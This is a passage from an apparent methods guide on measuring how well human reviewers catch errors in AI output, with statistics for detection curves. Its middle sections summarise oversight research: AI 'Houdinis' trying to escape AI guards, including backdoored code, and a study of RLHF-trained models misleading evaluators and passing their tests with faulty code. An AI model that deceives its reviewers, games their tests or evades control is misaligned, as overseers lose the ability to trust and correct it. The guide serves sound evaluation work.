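Length can also make a collection of easy tasks look like one hard task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Similarly, checking 60 dates at a minute each takes an hour and may strain a reviewer's attention, but no single date is hard to check. A proof that takes an hour to check may require the reviewer to keep the whole argument in mind. Expert time doesn't distinguish these two tasks either, so organisers should avoid plotting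 such different kinds of work on one curve.

### Estimating difficulty from a separate panel

Organisers can also give the items to a separate panel of people and work out each item's difficulty from who succeeds. The standard tool is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each person an ability a and each item a difficulty d, and assumes that

chance of a catch = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d)))

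A panel member with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of catching an error of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the organisers can set the zero point anywhere. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the panel's full table of catches and misses. This method takes into account that a catch by a weak panel member is stronger evidence that an error is easy to catch than a catch by a strong one.

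The model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every reviewer. This may not hold when reviewers have different specialities. For example, a pharmacist might find wrong doses easier to catch than misread scans, while a radiologist might find the reverse.

A panel measures difficulty more directly than timing does, but many people have to attempt each item. When panel members search for planted errors, the resulting difficulty rating also reflects both the task and the error, which the organisers want to separate. And the rating can't be assigned to new AI output, because nobody knows yet whether that output contains an error.

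A panel is more useful for checking a scale that takes less work to produce. Nguyen and Fithian did this for METR's tasks, with AIs in place of panel members. They used an extended Rasch model to estimate how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AIs, and compared the estimates with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose time horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases were tenfold. A curve with a flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line on all 12 measures they calculated, though some differences were small.

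This may be a problem for the running example, because four of its seven levels (2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes) lie in that flat stretch. The pattern may not hold for human reviewers, since people may behave differently from AIs and checking a task differs from doing it. But organisers shouldn't assume that reviewers will find a 16-minute check harder than a 4-minute one. They can test this with a small panel before paying for the full trial.

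Human time is a weaker measure of difficulty in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier research in which it poorly predicted AI success on questions about videos and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even software tasks that take humans a similar time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Reviewers' results may vary as much between errors of equal measured difficulty, so the analysis has to allow for that variation.

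### The gap between the AI and its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, took a different approach and asked how oversight depends on the difference in capability between the AI and its overseer. Both sides in their experiments were AI models. One model, the Guard, tried to keep control, and another, the Houdini, tried to escape it. The researchers played many pairs of models against each other and gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

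chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins 9% of the time. This is the Rasch model in different units, with the Houdini's rating as the difficulty.

The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general capability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They proposed that skill at a game stays flat until a model reaches some minimum capability, rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. They call this curve a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks. If g is general capability and the rise runs from g₁ to g₂, then

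- skill = E₁ when g is below g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₂ when g is above g₂

All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the four games that resemble oversight, the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified fitting the flat parts or only a straight line.

They used the fitted lines to predict the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, and a final AI 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, they obtained these estimates:

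| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program with a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The figure for Debate is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

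Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a search for planted errors, and its results give little support for using the capability gap as the scale for a detection curve. More capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of less capable Houdinis. In a review test every planted error already exists, so only the chance of getting past the reviewer matters.

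The gap is also the same for everything one model produces, so a hospital couldn't use it to separate easy summaries from hard ones. It may help an organisation judge when a new model is different enough to require a new test. But human reviewers have no Chatbot Arena rating, so someone would first have to put people and models on the same scale.

### Timing the items in the running example

The running example uses expert checking time. To place an item on the doubling scale, the hospital asks four experts who won't be test reviewers to check every statement in the item against the patient's record. They check the sound version, before anyone plants an error, because an expert who finds an error might stop early or spend extra time on it. The hospital takes the geometric mean of the four times. If one timing is usually within a factor of three of the truth, as METR found for its tasks, the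 geometric mean of four independent timings is usually within a factor of about 1.7.

Timing an expert's full check of each summary works for a test, but it would be pointless in daily use because the expert would already have checked the summary. The hospital therefore has to predict the time for new summaries from something quicker to measure, such as the length of the patient's record and the number of drugs. Those predictions will be less accurate than measured times.

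Suppose, again with invented figures, that only a third of the summaries with a given label really take the stated time. Another third take a quarter of it, and the remaining third take four times as long. This is roughly as much noise as METR found in its staff's estimates. Reviewers who follow the invented curve would then catch the following shares of errors:

| Minutes on the label | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
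|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, with accurate labels | 99% | 98% | 93% | 80% | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| Caught, with noisy labels | 97% | 93% | 82% | 68% | 53% | 37% | 22% |

The summaries labelled 4 minutes, for example, are an equal mixture of 1-minute, 4-minute and 16-minute checks. Reviewers catch 99%, 93% and 55% of errors on these respectively, for an average of 82%.

Noise in the labels flattens the curve. The point where reviewers catch half of the errors stays at 18 minutes, but the 90% limit falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, even though the reviewers are just as good. METR concluded that noise in its task lengths lowers its estimates of the 80% time horizon. If the labels were unrelated to the real checking times, and each level had the same number of items, the curve would be a horizontal line at 66%, with no 90% limit.

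A limit of 2.5 minutes is still correct for a hospital that uses these noisy labels every day, although it keeps the doctors from reviewing many summaries they could handle well. The dangerous mistake is to get a limit of 5 minutes from carefully timed test items and then apply it to rough predictions. The doctors would catch only 78% of the errors in summaries labelled 5 minutes, while the hospital believed they were catching 90%. The hospital should therefore label the test items with the prediction method it will use in daily work, and keep the experts' timings to check that method's accuracy.

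## Building a test set of flawed and sound AI output

Once the hospital has a scale of difficulty, it needs some summaries whose errors it knows and others it knows have none. These serve the same purpose as the cracked and uncracked metal parts, or specimens, in an inspection trial.

### Guidance from cracked specimens

The Department of Defense advises contractors to make specimens that closely resemble the parts in service in alloy, machining and surface finish. The cracks should grow as they would in the field, or the trial may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". A machined notch is enough to check that a probe passes over the right places, but it doesn't show how the probe responds to a real fatigue crack. The ideal specimen is a part that cracked in service, if someone can measure the crack.

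For the hospital, this means using summaries of real stays, written in the usual layout by the model version whose output its doctors will review. An error made by changing a random digit is like a machined notch. It may show whether a doctor reads every line, but the model may rarely make that kind of error.

The Department also wants at least three uncracked sites for every cracked one, to measure false calls and deter guessing. One piece of metal can supply several sites, as long as knowing about one doesn't help the inspector judge the others. The sentences of a summary don't meet this condition when reviewers know that a flawed summary contains exactly one error, because they can stop reading once they find it. The hospital therefore needs whole summaries without errors.

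Reviewers should not see the test items before the trial, though they may practise on a small separate set. A doctor who remembers a wrong dose from an earlier test can catch it again without checking anything, so a hospital should keep its test items private and replace any that its reviewers have seen.

Trials also tend to include too many large cracks, because small ones are hard to make and often turn out larger than planned. Litvak (2026) had similar trouble when planting errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* AI reviewers found the first batch so easily that Litvak had to make harder ones. Too many obvious errors at every level of difficulty raise the whole detection curve.

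### Natural errors, and the ones nobody found

A natural error is one the model made on its own, like a crack that formed while a part was in service. The hospital could easily collect natural errors from its records of past reviews, but those records contain only the errors that someone caught.

Suppose the model has made 100 errors in summaries that take 16 minutes to check. Doctors have a 90% chance of catching each of 50 conspicuous errors and a 20% chance of catching each of 50 subtle ones, for an average of 55%, as on the invented detection curve. The hospital builds its test from the 55 errors that doctors catch in routine review, about 45 conspicuous and 10 subtle. New reviewers will catch about 42 or 43 of these, so the hospital will measure a catch rate of 77% instead of 55%.

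In general, if the chance of a catch varies between errors with mean m and variance v, a set made of errors that one earlier reviewer caught gives an expected rate of

m + v/m

An error that nobody can see never enters the test set, so the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors is too high unless all the errors are equally easy to catch.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, noticed this bias in their data. They had one set of ChatGPT programs in which a rater had found a bug, and another in which contractors had planted bugs. The natural bugs were typically easier for people to spot, and the researchers note that a person had already caught each of them once.

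They also had an AI critic examine answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its criticism, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated flawless answers without any criticism, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. But a test set built only from errors the first raters reported would have left out all of these problems.

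An AI checker can add errors that people overlooked to the test set, but it has blind spots of its own. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran one on 60 published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them. It found 60% of the 90 mistakes they planted in papers they had co-written. If it finds natural mistakes at that rate, the 60 papers contain about 440, and it missed roughly 175 of them.

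A less biased method is to pick AI output at random and have experts check all of it, without a time limit, whether or not anyone suspects an error. The accuracy of the labels then depends on how carefully the experts check. For computer code, automatic tests can replace the experts, but tests can also be wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used simulations to label 120 pairs of circuit designs, each with one correct and one faulty version. In six pairs, the "faulty" version worked properly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the bugs that AI reviewers appeared to miss.

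Labeling sound items as flawed lowers the measured catch rate so much because a good reviewer "misses" the non-existent error every time. On the invented curve, reviewers catch 93% of errors in 4-minute items. If 5% of the items labeled flawed are actually sound, the measured rate falls to about 88%, and the hospital may wrongly conclude that its reviewers catch less than 90% of errors.

### Errors planted by experts

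When an expert plants an error, the organisers know where it is and what the text should say instead. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, but they differed from the mistakes the model makes on its own.

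Experts can plant only the errors they think of. Some will be too obvious, and others will be subtler than anything the model would produce. Organisers may use a trial run to find unclear instructions or invalid errors, but they should not choose errors by how often people catch them. Keeping only the errors that a few trial readers miss makes the catch rate artificially low, and discarding those errors makes it artificially high.

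A second expert also needs to confirm that each planted error really is an error, since some turn out to be invalid, as several did in the teaching-video experiment by Dong and colleagues. The rest of the item needs checking too, because if the summary already contained an error, a doctor who reports that one instead will seem to have missed the planted error and raised a false alarm.

### Errors generated by another model

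Models can plant errors in large numbers at little cost. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a procedure with five steps to put errors into research papers:

1. A program lists passages suitable for a change, such as equations and claims.
2. A model rewrites some of them and explains why each new version is wrong.
3. Software discards changes that overlap or break the document's formatting.
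4. A second model discards changes that look like typing errors or leave the passage correct.
5. The remaining changes go into the paper.

The researchers then examined 40 of the finished errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all. So organisers still need people to check the results, even with two models and several filters.

Code again allows a stricter check, because programs can be run against tests. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks to 917 students, who used an AI assistant. Whenever the assistant wrote a correct program, a model produced five altered versions, and the students received the first one that still ran but failed a hidden test. For about one correct program in seven, none of the five versions met both conditions.

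The students also encountered natural bugs, because some of the assistant's programs were wrong from the start. In their first response to a bug, they resolved 90% of the planted bugs and 51% of the natural ones. When they edited the code themselves, the median change was 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones. Pădurean and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison of difficulty. The planted bugs were small changes to working programs, whereas natural bugs often came from a student's unclear request. The students also saw which tests had failed, so the figures measure how well they repaired bugs they already knew about.

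Researchers can check whether generated errors are realistic by asking people to tell them from natural ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried this with software bugs and were right 55% of the time. They judged 65% of the real bugs to be real, but also 55% of the synthetic ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gave a similar task to judges with more than five years of Python experience and found no evidence that they could reliably tell the two apart. These results are encouraging, but a synthetic bug and a real one can look equally natural once pointed out and still differ in how hard they are to find.

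Mahmud compared how often real and artificial bugs are missed, using AI rather than human reviewers. For each of 42 circuit designs, the study used a real bug from a code-writing model and an artificial one made by a mechanical rule, such as swapping one operator for another. Twelve AI models reviewed all of them and missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to notice, whereas a model's own bug is part of code generated to look right.

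This seems to contradict McAleese and colleagues, whose natural bugs were easier to spot than the planted ones. The most likely explanation is that the researchers obtained their bugs differently. McAleese and colleagues' natural bugs were ones that people had noticed, and their planted bugs came from experts trying to be subtle. Mahmud's natural bugs had failed a simulation, whether or not anyone could see them, and the artificial ones followed a simple rule. Readers can therefore infer little about difficulty from the labels "natural" and "planted" unless the organisers also report how they chose the errors.

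### Missing information

Litvak's experiment shows why a test set needs more than one type of error. Litvak started with a list of 62 types of error in psychology research, from faulty statistics to unjustified conclusions, then planted 100 errors, ten in each of ten papers, by altering or deleting text. The best AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

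The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure and exclusion. This left no wrong sentence in the paper, though a careful reader should ask about the missing information.

Litvak tested AI reviewers, and people may be better or worse at noticing omissions. The test also did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments about other matters were justified. Litvak made the errors harder over several rounds, so the catch rate of 71% depends partly on when the rounds stopped, and only some of the errors were checked by hand. A test set made only of wrong statements cannot be used to measure whether reviewers notice what is missing.

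Catch rates also differ greatly between other types of error, and the pattern varies from test to test. Nguyen and colleagues' best AI system caught 85% of errors in experimental design but only 47% of small changes to mathematics. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did best on mathematics and formulas, where it caught 67%. The two studies used different models and defined their categories differently, so neither ranking is a safe guide for a hospital. But an average catch rate depends on how many errors of each type the organisers include.

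### Are the remaining errors the hardest to see?

There is also an argument that no planted error can represent the natural errors that matter most. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model produce answers with high predicted ratings. This training discourages errors that the raters recognise, but an answer containing an error they miss can still earn a high rating.

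In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this argument for AI agents that do AI safety research. They expect training on human approval to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect "alien mistakes", which no person would make, so reviewers may not look for them. They focus on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and concede that many of today's errors are still relatively easy to catch.

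In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers got the correct answers about the stories from people who had worked without a time limit, and checked the programs with an extensive set of tests.

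"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" compared each model before and after RLHF, using questions that both versions got wrong. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it. With a different reward model, the share rose from 47% to 70%. On the programming task, the share rose by 18 percentage points. That training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. Afterwards, the model produced faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

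In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive any of the story text. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but had no sound basis for rewarding correct answers.

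When the three researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept the general risk but think the original experiment exaggerated its size.

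Wen and colleagues' results still show that people accept more errors after training that rewards persuasion and cannot reward truth. They don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when raters can check the answers, and the models are old and small by current standards. If the argument is right, the effect should be strongest on tasks that are hard for raters to check. A detection curve based on planted errors would then be roughly correct for easy items but too high for hard ones.

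### Comparing natural and planted errors

Organisers can look for this gap by putting planted and natural errors into the same test, at the same difficulty levels and in the same proportions by type. The natural errors must come from a full check of randomly chosen output, because using errors reviewers have already reported would hide the gap. Suppose reviewers catch 93% of planted errors in 4-minute summaries but only 80% of natural ones. The hospital then cannot claim a 90% detection rate at that level, despite the result for planted errors.

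Organisers should also find out which types of error the model makes before they plant any. Litvak gave each category roughly equal weight because nobody knew how common each was in real papers. As a remedy, Litvak considers estimating the true number of errors of each type from the number found and the catch rate. If reviewers catch 10% of one type, the true number is probably ten times what they find. This method fails for types that nobody catches.

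The hospital must do all of this on output from the current model, so it needs a new random sample whenever it changes the model. It also needs to guard against errors that its experts miss. For research on oversight, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. The hospital can similarly give its experts information that the reviewers lack, such as the pharmacy's log of the doses it supplied.

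### A test set for the running example

All the numbers here are invented. The hospital draws 300 summaries at random from the current model version, spread evenly over the seven levels from 1 to 64 minutes. Two experts separately check each summary in full, without a time limit, and a third settles disagreements. The first two experts' checks take about 180 hours in total. An AI checker then looks for errors they missed, and the experts confirm or reject what it reports. In all, they find 60 statements that contradict a patient's record, and the hospital uses these to set the mix of errors in its test.

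| Type of error | Example | Natural errors in the sample | Flawed summaries at each level | Total over seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 50 mg instead of 5 mg | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Wrong date or order | A drug's stop date is a day too early | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong status | A drug that doctors stopped appears as current | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Invented finding | A normal scan, when the patient refused the scan | 12 | 2 | 14 |
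| Wrong side or person | The left knee instead of the right | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| **All types** | | **60** | **10** | **70** |

Every level has the same mix of error types, so a fall in the catch rate from easy to hard summaries can't be due to a change in that mix. Of the ten flawed summaries at each level, four contain a natural error, one from each of the first four types. If the sample has too few natural errors at some level, the experts check more summaries there. They correct any other errors in the four summaries, because the hospital's claim is about summaries with one error each.

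Experts who won't be reviewers plant the other six errors. They model these on the natural ones and keep the same balance of glaring and subtle errors at every level. For each planted error, they note the sentence that contains it and the correct fact, and a colleague confirms both against the patient's record.

The hospital adds at least ten sound summaries from other patients at each level. It treats all these counts as provisional until it works out how many items it needs and what share should be flawed. The four experts who time each full check also confirm the summary is sound before anyone plants an error. Someone then rewords a sentence in each summary that stays sound, without changing its meaning, so that reviewers can't identify the flawed ones by traces of editing.

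Omissions need separate treatment because the hospital's scoring rule requires the doctor to mark the sentence with the error, which is impossible if the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The hospital therefore adds two summaries with an important omission at each level, 14 in all. It counts a catch when the doctor writes down the missing fact, and reports these results separately. Passing the main test shows only that the doctors catch false statements, so the hospital may still need another way to make sure that summaries include allergies.

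## Fitting a curve to caught-or-missed results

Suppose the hospital discards one flawed summary at each level because experts dispute its error. Nine remain at each of the seven levels, 63 in all. Each goes to a single doctor, since repeated reviews of the same summary need a different analysis. In this invented result, the doctors catch 41 of the 63 errors:

| Minutes for a full expert check | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
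|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share caught | 100% | 100% | 89% | 78% | 56% | 22% | 11% |

Hit/miss analysis fits a detection curve to these counts. The Department of Defense advises analysts to plot the data first. In this case, the catch rate falls steadily as tasks get harder, and no difficulty level departs from the trend.

As with cracks grouped by length, the shares alone give an unreliable estimate of the 90% limit. One more catch at 4 minutes would have moved the apparent limit from below 4 minutes to above it. A fitted curve is less sensitive to any single result because it uses all 63.

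### Estimating the curve

The hospital uses the form that Berens and Hovey chose for cracks:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βx

Here p is the chance of a catch and x is the base-2 logarithm of the minutes. Any choice of α and β gives a chance of a catch at each level. To judge a choice, software multiplies together the chance of a catch for every caught error and the chance of a miss for every missed one. The product is the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly these results if that curve were true. The 4-minute level, with eight catches and one miss, contributes p⁸(1 − p). A product of 63 such numbers is tiny, so software adds their logarithms instead:

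ln L = Σ [cᵢ ln pᵢ + (9 − cᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where cᵢ is the number of catches at level i. It then searches for the α and β that make this sum as large as possible. For the hospital's results they are α = 4.95 and β = 1.21.

Both limits follow from the log-odds of a catch. At the 50% limit the odds are even, so the log-odds are 0. At the 90% limit the odds are nine to one, so the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20.

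- 50% limit: x = α/β = 4.95/1.21 = 4.09, or 17 minutes
- 90% limit: x = (α − ln 9)/β = (4.95 − 2.20)/1.21 = 2.27, or 4.8 minutes

The true curve, with α = 5 and β = 1.2, has its limits at 18 and 5.0 minutes, so this trial came close.

In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) prefer to describe the curve by its midpoint, α/β, and its spread, 1/β, because both are in the same units as the horizontal axis. They suppose that each inspection has its own limit, the flaw that the inspector would only just detect that time, and that the curve describes how this limit varies. On this reading, a doctor's limit is above 17 minutes on half of all occasions and below it on the rest. The Department of Defense treats the S-shape only as a convenient description and warns against interpreting it as a distribution, but both readings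 lead to the same limits.

### Choosing the shape

The Department of Defense's software offers four curves, each with two parameters. In the table below, z stands for α − βx. The last three columns show the results of fitting each curve to the hospital's 63 results. Deviance is −2 ln L, and a smaller value means a better fit.

| Curve | Chance of a catch | Shape as difficulty rises | 50% limit | 90% limit | Deviance |
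|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1/(1 + exp(−z)) | Symmetric | 17 min | 4.8 min | 44.8 |
| Probit | Area under the normal bell curve to the left of z | Symmetric, with slightly shorter tails | 17 min | 4.7 min | 44.6 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−exp(z)) | Stays near 100% for longer, then has a long tail towards zero | 15 min | 4.7 min | 44.8 |
| Log-log | exp(−exp(−z)) | Leaves 100% gradually, then drops quickly to zero | 20 min | 4.2 min | 45.8 |

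All four curves fit far better than a flat line at 50%, which has a deviance of 87.3. But their deviances differ by little more than 1, so 63 results aren't enough to tell which shape is right. The 90% limit still depends on the shape, ranging from 4.2 to 4.8 minutes.

The Department of Defense finds that the logit is usually the best choice overall. It also warns analysts against trying several curves and picking the one with the most favourable limit. In one of its examples, using the logarithm of crack length instead of the length itself raised the 90/95 limit from 0.197 to 0.211 inches. The hospital should therefore choose the curve and the scale before it sees any results, and use the same ones in later trials.

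### Calculating the 90/95 limit

An estimate of 4.8 minutes from 63 results could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The likely error depends on how much information each result provides about the curve, which statisticians measure with the information matrix. For the logit curve, an item with a chance p of being caught has weight w = p(1 − p) in that matrix. The weight is greatest when p is 50% and close to zero when a catch is almost certain.

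The calculation below uses the true curve, to find what a trial of this size should typically achieve.

| Minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight of one item | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.159 | 0.248 | 0.197 | 0.090 |

With nine items per level, the matrix needs three sums:

- 9 Σw = 7.065
- 9 Σwx = 28.243
- 9 Σwx² = 124.338

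Its determinant is 7.065 × 124.338 − 28.243² = 80.8. Inverting the matrix gives the variances of the two estimates and their covariance:

- variance of α = 124.338/80.8 = 1.539
- variance of β = 7.065/80.8 = 0.0874
- covariance of α and β = 28.243/80.8 = 0.3495

The estimated log odds at difficulty x, which are α − βx, therefore have the variance

V(x) = 1.539 − 2(0.3495)x + 0.0874x²

A one-sided 95% lower bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. At 2 minutes, where x = 1, V is 0.927 and the standard error is 0.963. The log odds on the true curve are 3.8, so the bound is 3.8 − 1.645 × 0.963 = 2.216, which corresponds to a catch rate of 90.2%. The same steps at the other levels give:

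| Minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a catch | 99% | 98% | 93% | 80% | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| Typical lower bound | 95% | 90% | 81% | 65% | 40% | 14% | 3% |

The bound crosses 90% at 2.0 minutes, so a typical trial of this size can't support the hospital's claim of 90% up to 4 minutes, even though the claim is true. The hospital will usually need a larger sample to support it.

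As a check, we can apply the same method to the values fitted to the actual counts, 4.95 and 1.21, instead of the true values. This again gives a 90/95 limit of 2.0 minutes, though it is only one trial. The matrix implies that if the hospital repeated the trial many times, 95% of its estimated 90% limits would fall between roughly 2.5 and 10 minutes.

### Bounds from the likelihood itself

The calculation above uses the Wald method, which treats the log-likelihood as symmetric around its peak. In a small trial, the log-likelihood can be lopsided. In the Department of Defense's example with 92 results, the region of plausible parameters was visibly lopsided, and an ellipse centred on the best estimate approximated it poorly.

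The likelihood-ratio method uses the likelihood's actual shape and rules out curves that make the results too improbable. For a one-sided 95% bound on a single quantity, analysts keep every curve whose deviance is within 2.71 of the minimum. The hospital's best curve has a deviance of 44.8, so they keep the curve with α = 4 and β = 1, which has a deviance of 45.5 and a 90% limit of only 3.5 minutes. The 90/95 limit by this method is the lowest 90% limit among the retained curves, which is 2.3 minutes, from the curve with α = 3.22 and β = 0.83.

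A second Wald calculation, which puts the standard error on the 90% limit itself instead of on the curve, gives 2.7 minutes for the same results. The hospital could thus report 2.0, 2.3 or 2.7 minutes with correct arithmetic, which is another reason to name the method in advance. Xia and colleagues consider the Wald method usually adequate for 60 or more flaws if the data are not sparse in an important part of the range, but they accept that likelihood methods have better theoretical properties. The hospital has barely 60 items and only one miss among the 27 easiest, so the likelihood-ratio method is the safer choice here.

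### One point or the whole curve

Each of these bounds applies to one point on the curve. If the hospital reads off lower bounds for all seven levels, it can have 95% confidence in any one of them but less in all seven together, so a 95% band for the whole curve has to be wider.

Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, drew such a band for a neural network that looks for cracks in photographs. They selected 239 photographs from routine bridge inspections in which inspectors' marks showed the length of the crack, and recorded whether the network found it. With length a in millimetres, their fitted curve is

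ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.890 + 0.858 ln(a)

The fitted curve puts the 50% limit at 9 mm and the 90% limit at about 117 mm. To get the band, they kept every pair of parameters whose deviance was within 5.99 of the minimum. This cutoff is larger than it would be for a single parameter because both parameters can vary at once. They then drew the curve for each pair and used the highest and lowest values at each length as the edges of the band.

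For the hospital's results, an allowance of 5.99 lowers the difficulty at which the bound crosses 90% from 2.3 to 1.4 minutes. The hospital would need this wider band to quote catch rates at several difficulties at once, but not for its 90/95 limit. The fitted curve only falls as difficulty rises, so a bound of 90% at one difficulty also covers everything easier. Software can differ in whether its stated confidence applies to one quantity or to both parameters together, and the difference may not be obvious. *Gonogo* (2020), a program for analysing experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, converts between the two. By its formula, a region that gives 95% confidence in one quantity gives only 85% confidence in both parameters together.

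Kompanets and colleagues compared their network with two published curves for human bridge inspectors. The 90% limit is 372 mm on the curve from an industry guideline and 139 mm on the curve from an experiment by Campbell and colleagues. The second limit is just beyond the longest crack in that experiment (about 137 mm). Campbell and colleagues used plain length instead of its logarithm, and their formula gives a crack of zero length a 38% chance of detection, which shows that a curve can describe the middle of the data well and still give absurd values at the end.

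The network's 90% limit is also an average over photographs of very different quality. When Kompanets and colleagues added image resolution to the formula, the deviance fell by 69.66, more than the 3.84 needed to justify one extra parameter at the 5% level. With resolution included, the 90% limit is about 370 mm for photographs with 1.5 pixels per millimetre and about 20 mm for those with 17. A hospital could add the size of the error to its own curve in the same way. The comparison with human inspectors needs some caution because an inspector had already found and marked every crack in the photographs. The photographs may therefore include too few of the cracks that people overlook, and the marks may have helped the network.

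### Reviewers who sometimes skim

All four two-parameter curves rise to 100% for easy enough items. A tired doctor may approve a summary after a glance, however easy it is to check. If this happens with 12% of summaries and the doctor misses the error each time, the detection curve has a ceiling of 88%:

p = 0.88/(1 + exp(−(5 − 1.2x)))

The table compares this true curve with the two-parameter logit curve that fits it best, as a very large trial would find it.

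| Minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a catch, with skimming | 87% | 86% | 82% | 71% | 48% | 24% | 9% |
| Two-parameter fit | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 15% |

The fitted curve has a 90% limit of 1.7 minutes, but these doctors catch at most 88% of errors, even on the easiest tasks. The curve can't level off at 88%, so it slopes more gently and overestimates their catch rate on easy tasks.

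A larger sample makes this mistake more dangerous. With nine items per level, the typical lower bound is 83% at 1 minute, so the hospital would make no claim. With 100 items per level, the bound rises above 90% and gives a 90/95 limit of 1.2 minutes, so the hospital would have apparently strong evidence for a false claim. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, which documents the software written to accompany the Department of Defense's handbook, lists random misses unrelated to size as a cause of such ceilings. It warns that any answer the standard program produces in such cases will be wrong.

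The remedy is a third parameter. The Department of Defense describes a curve with a minimum above zero and notes that analysts can define a similar one with a maximum below 100%. For a ceiling c, the formula is

p = c/(1 + exp(−(α − βx)))

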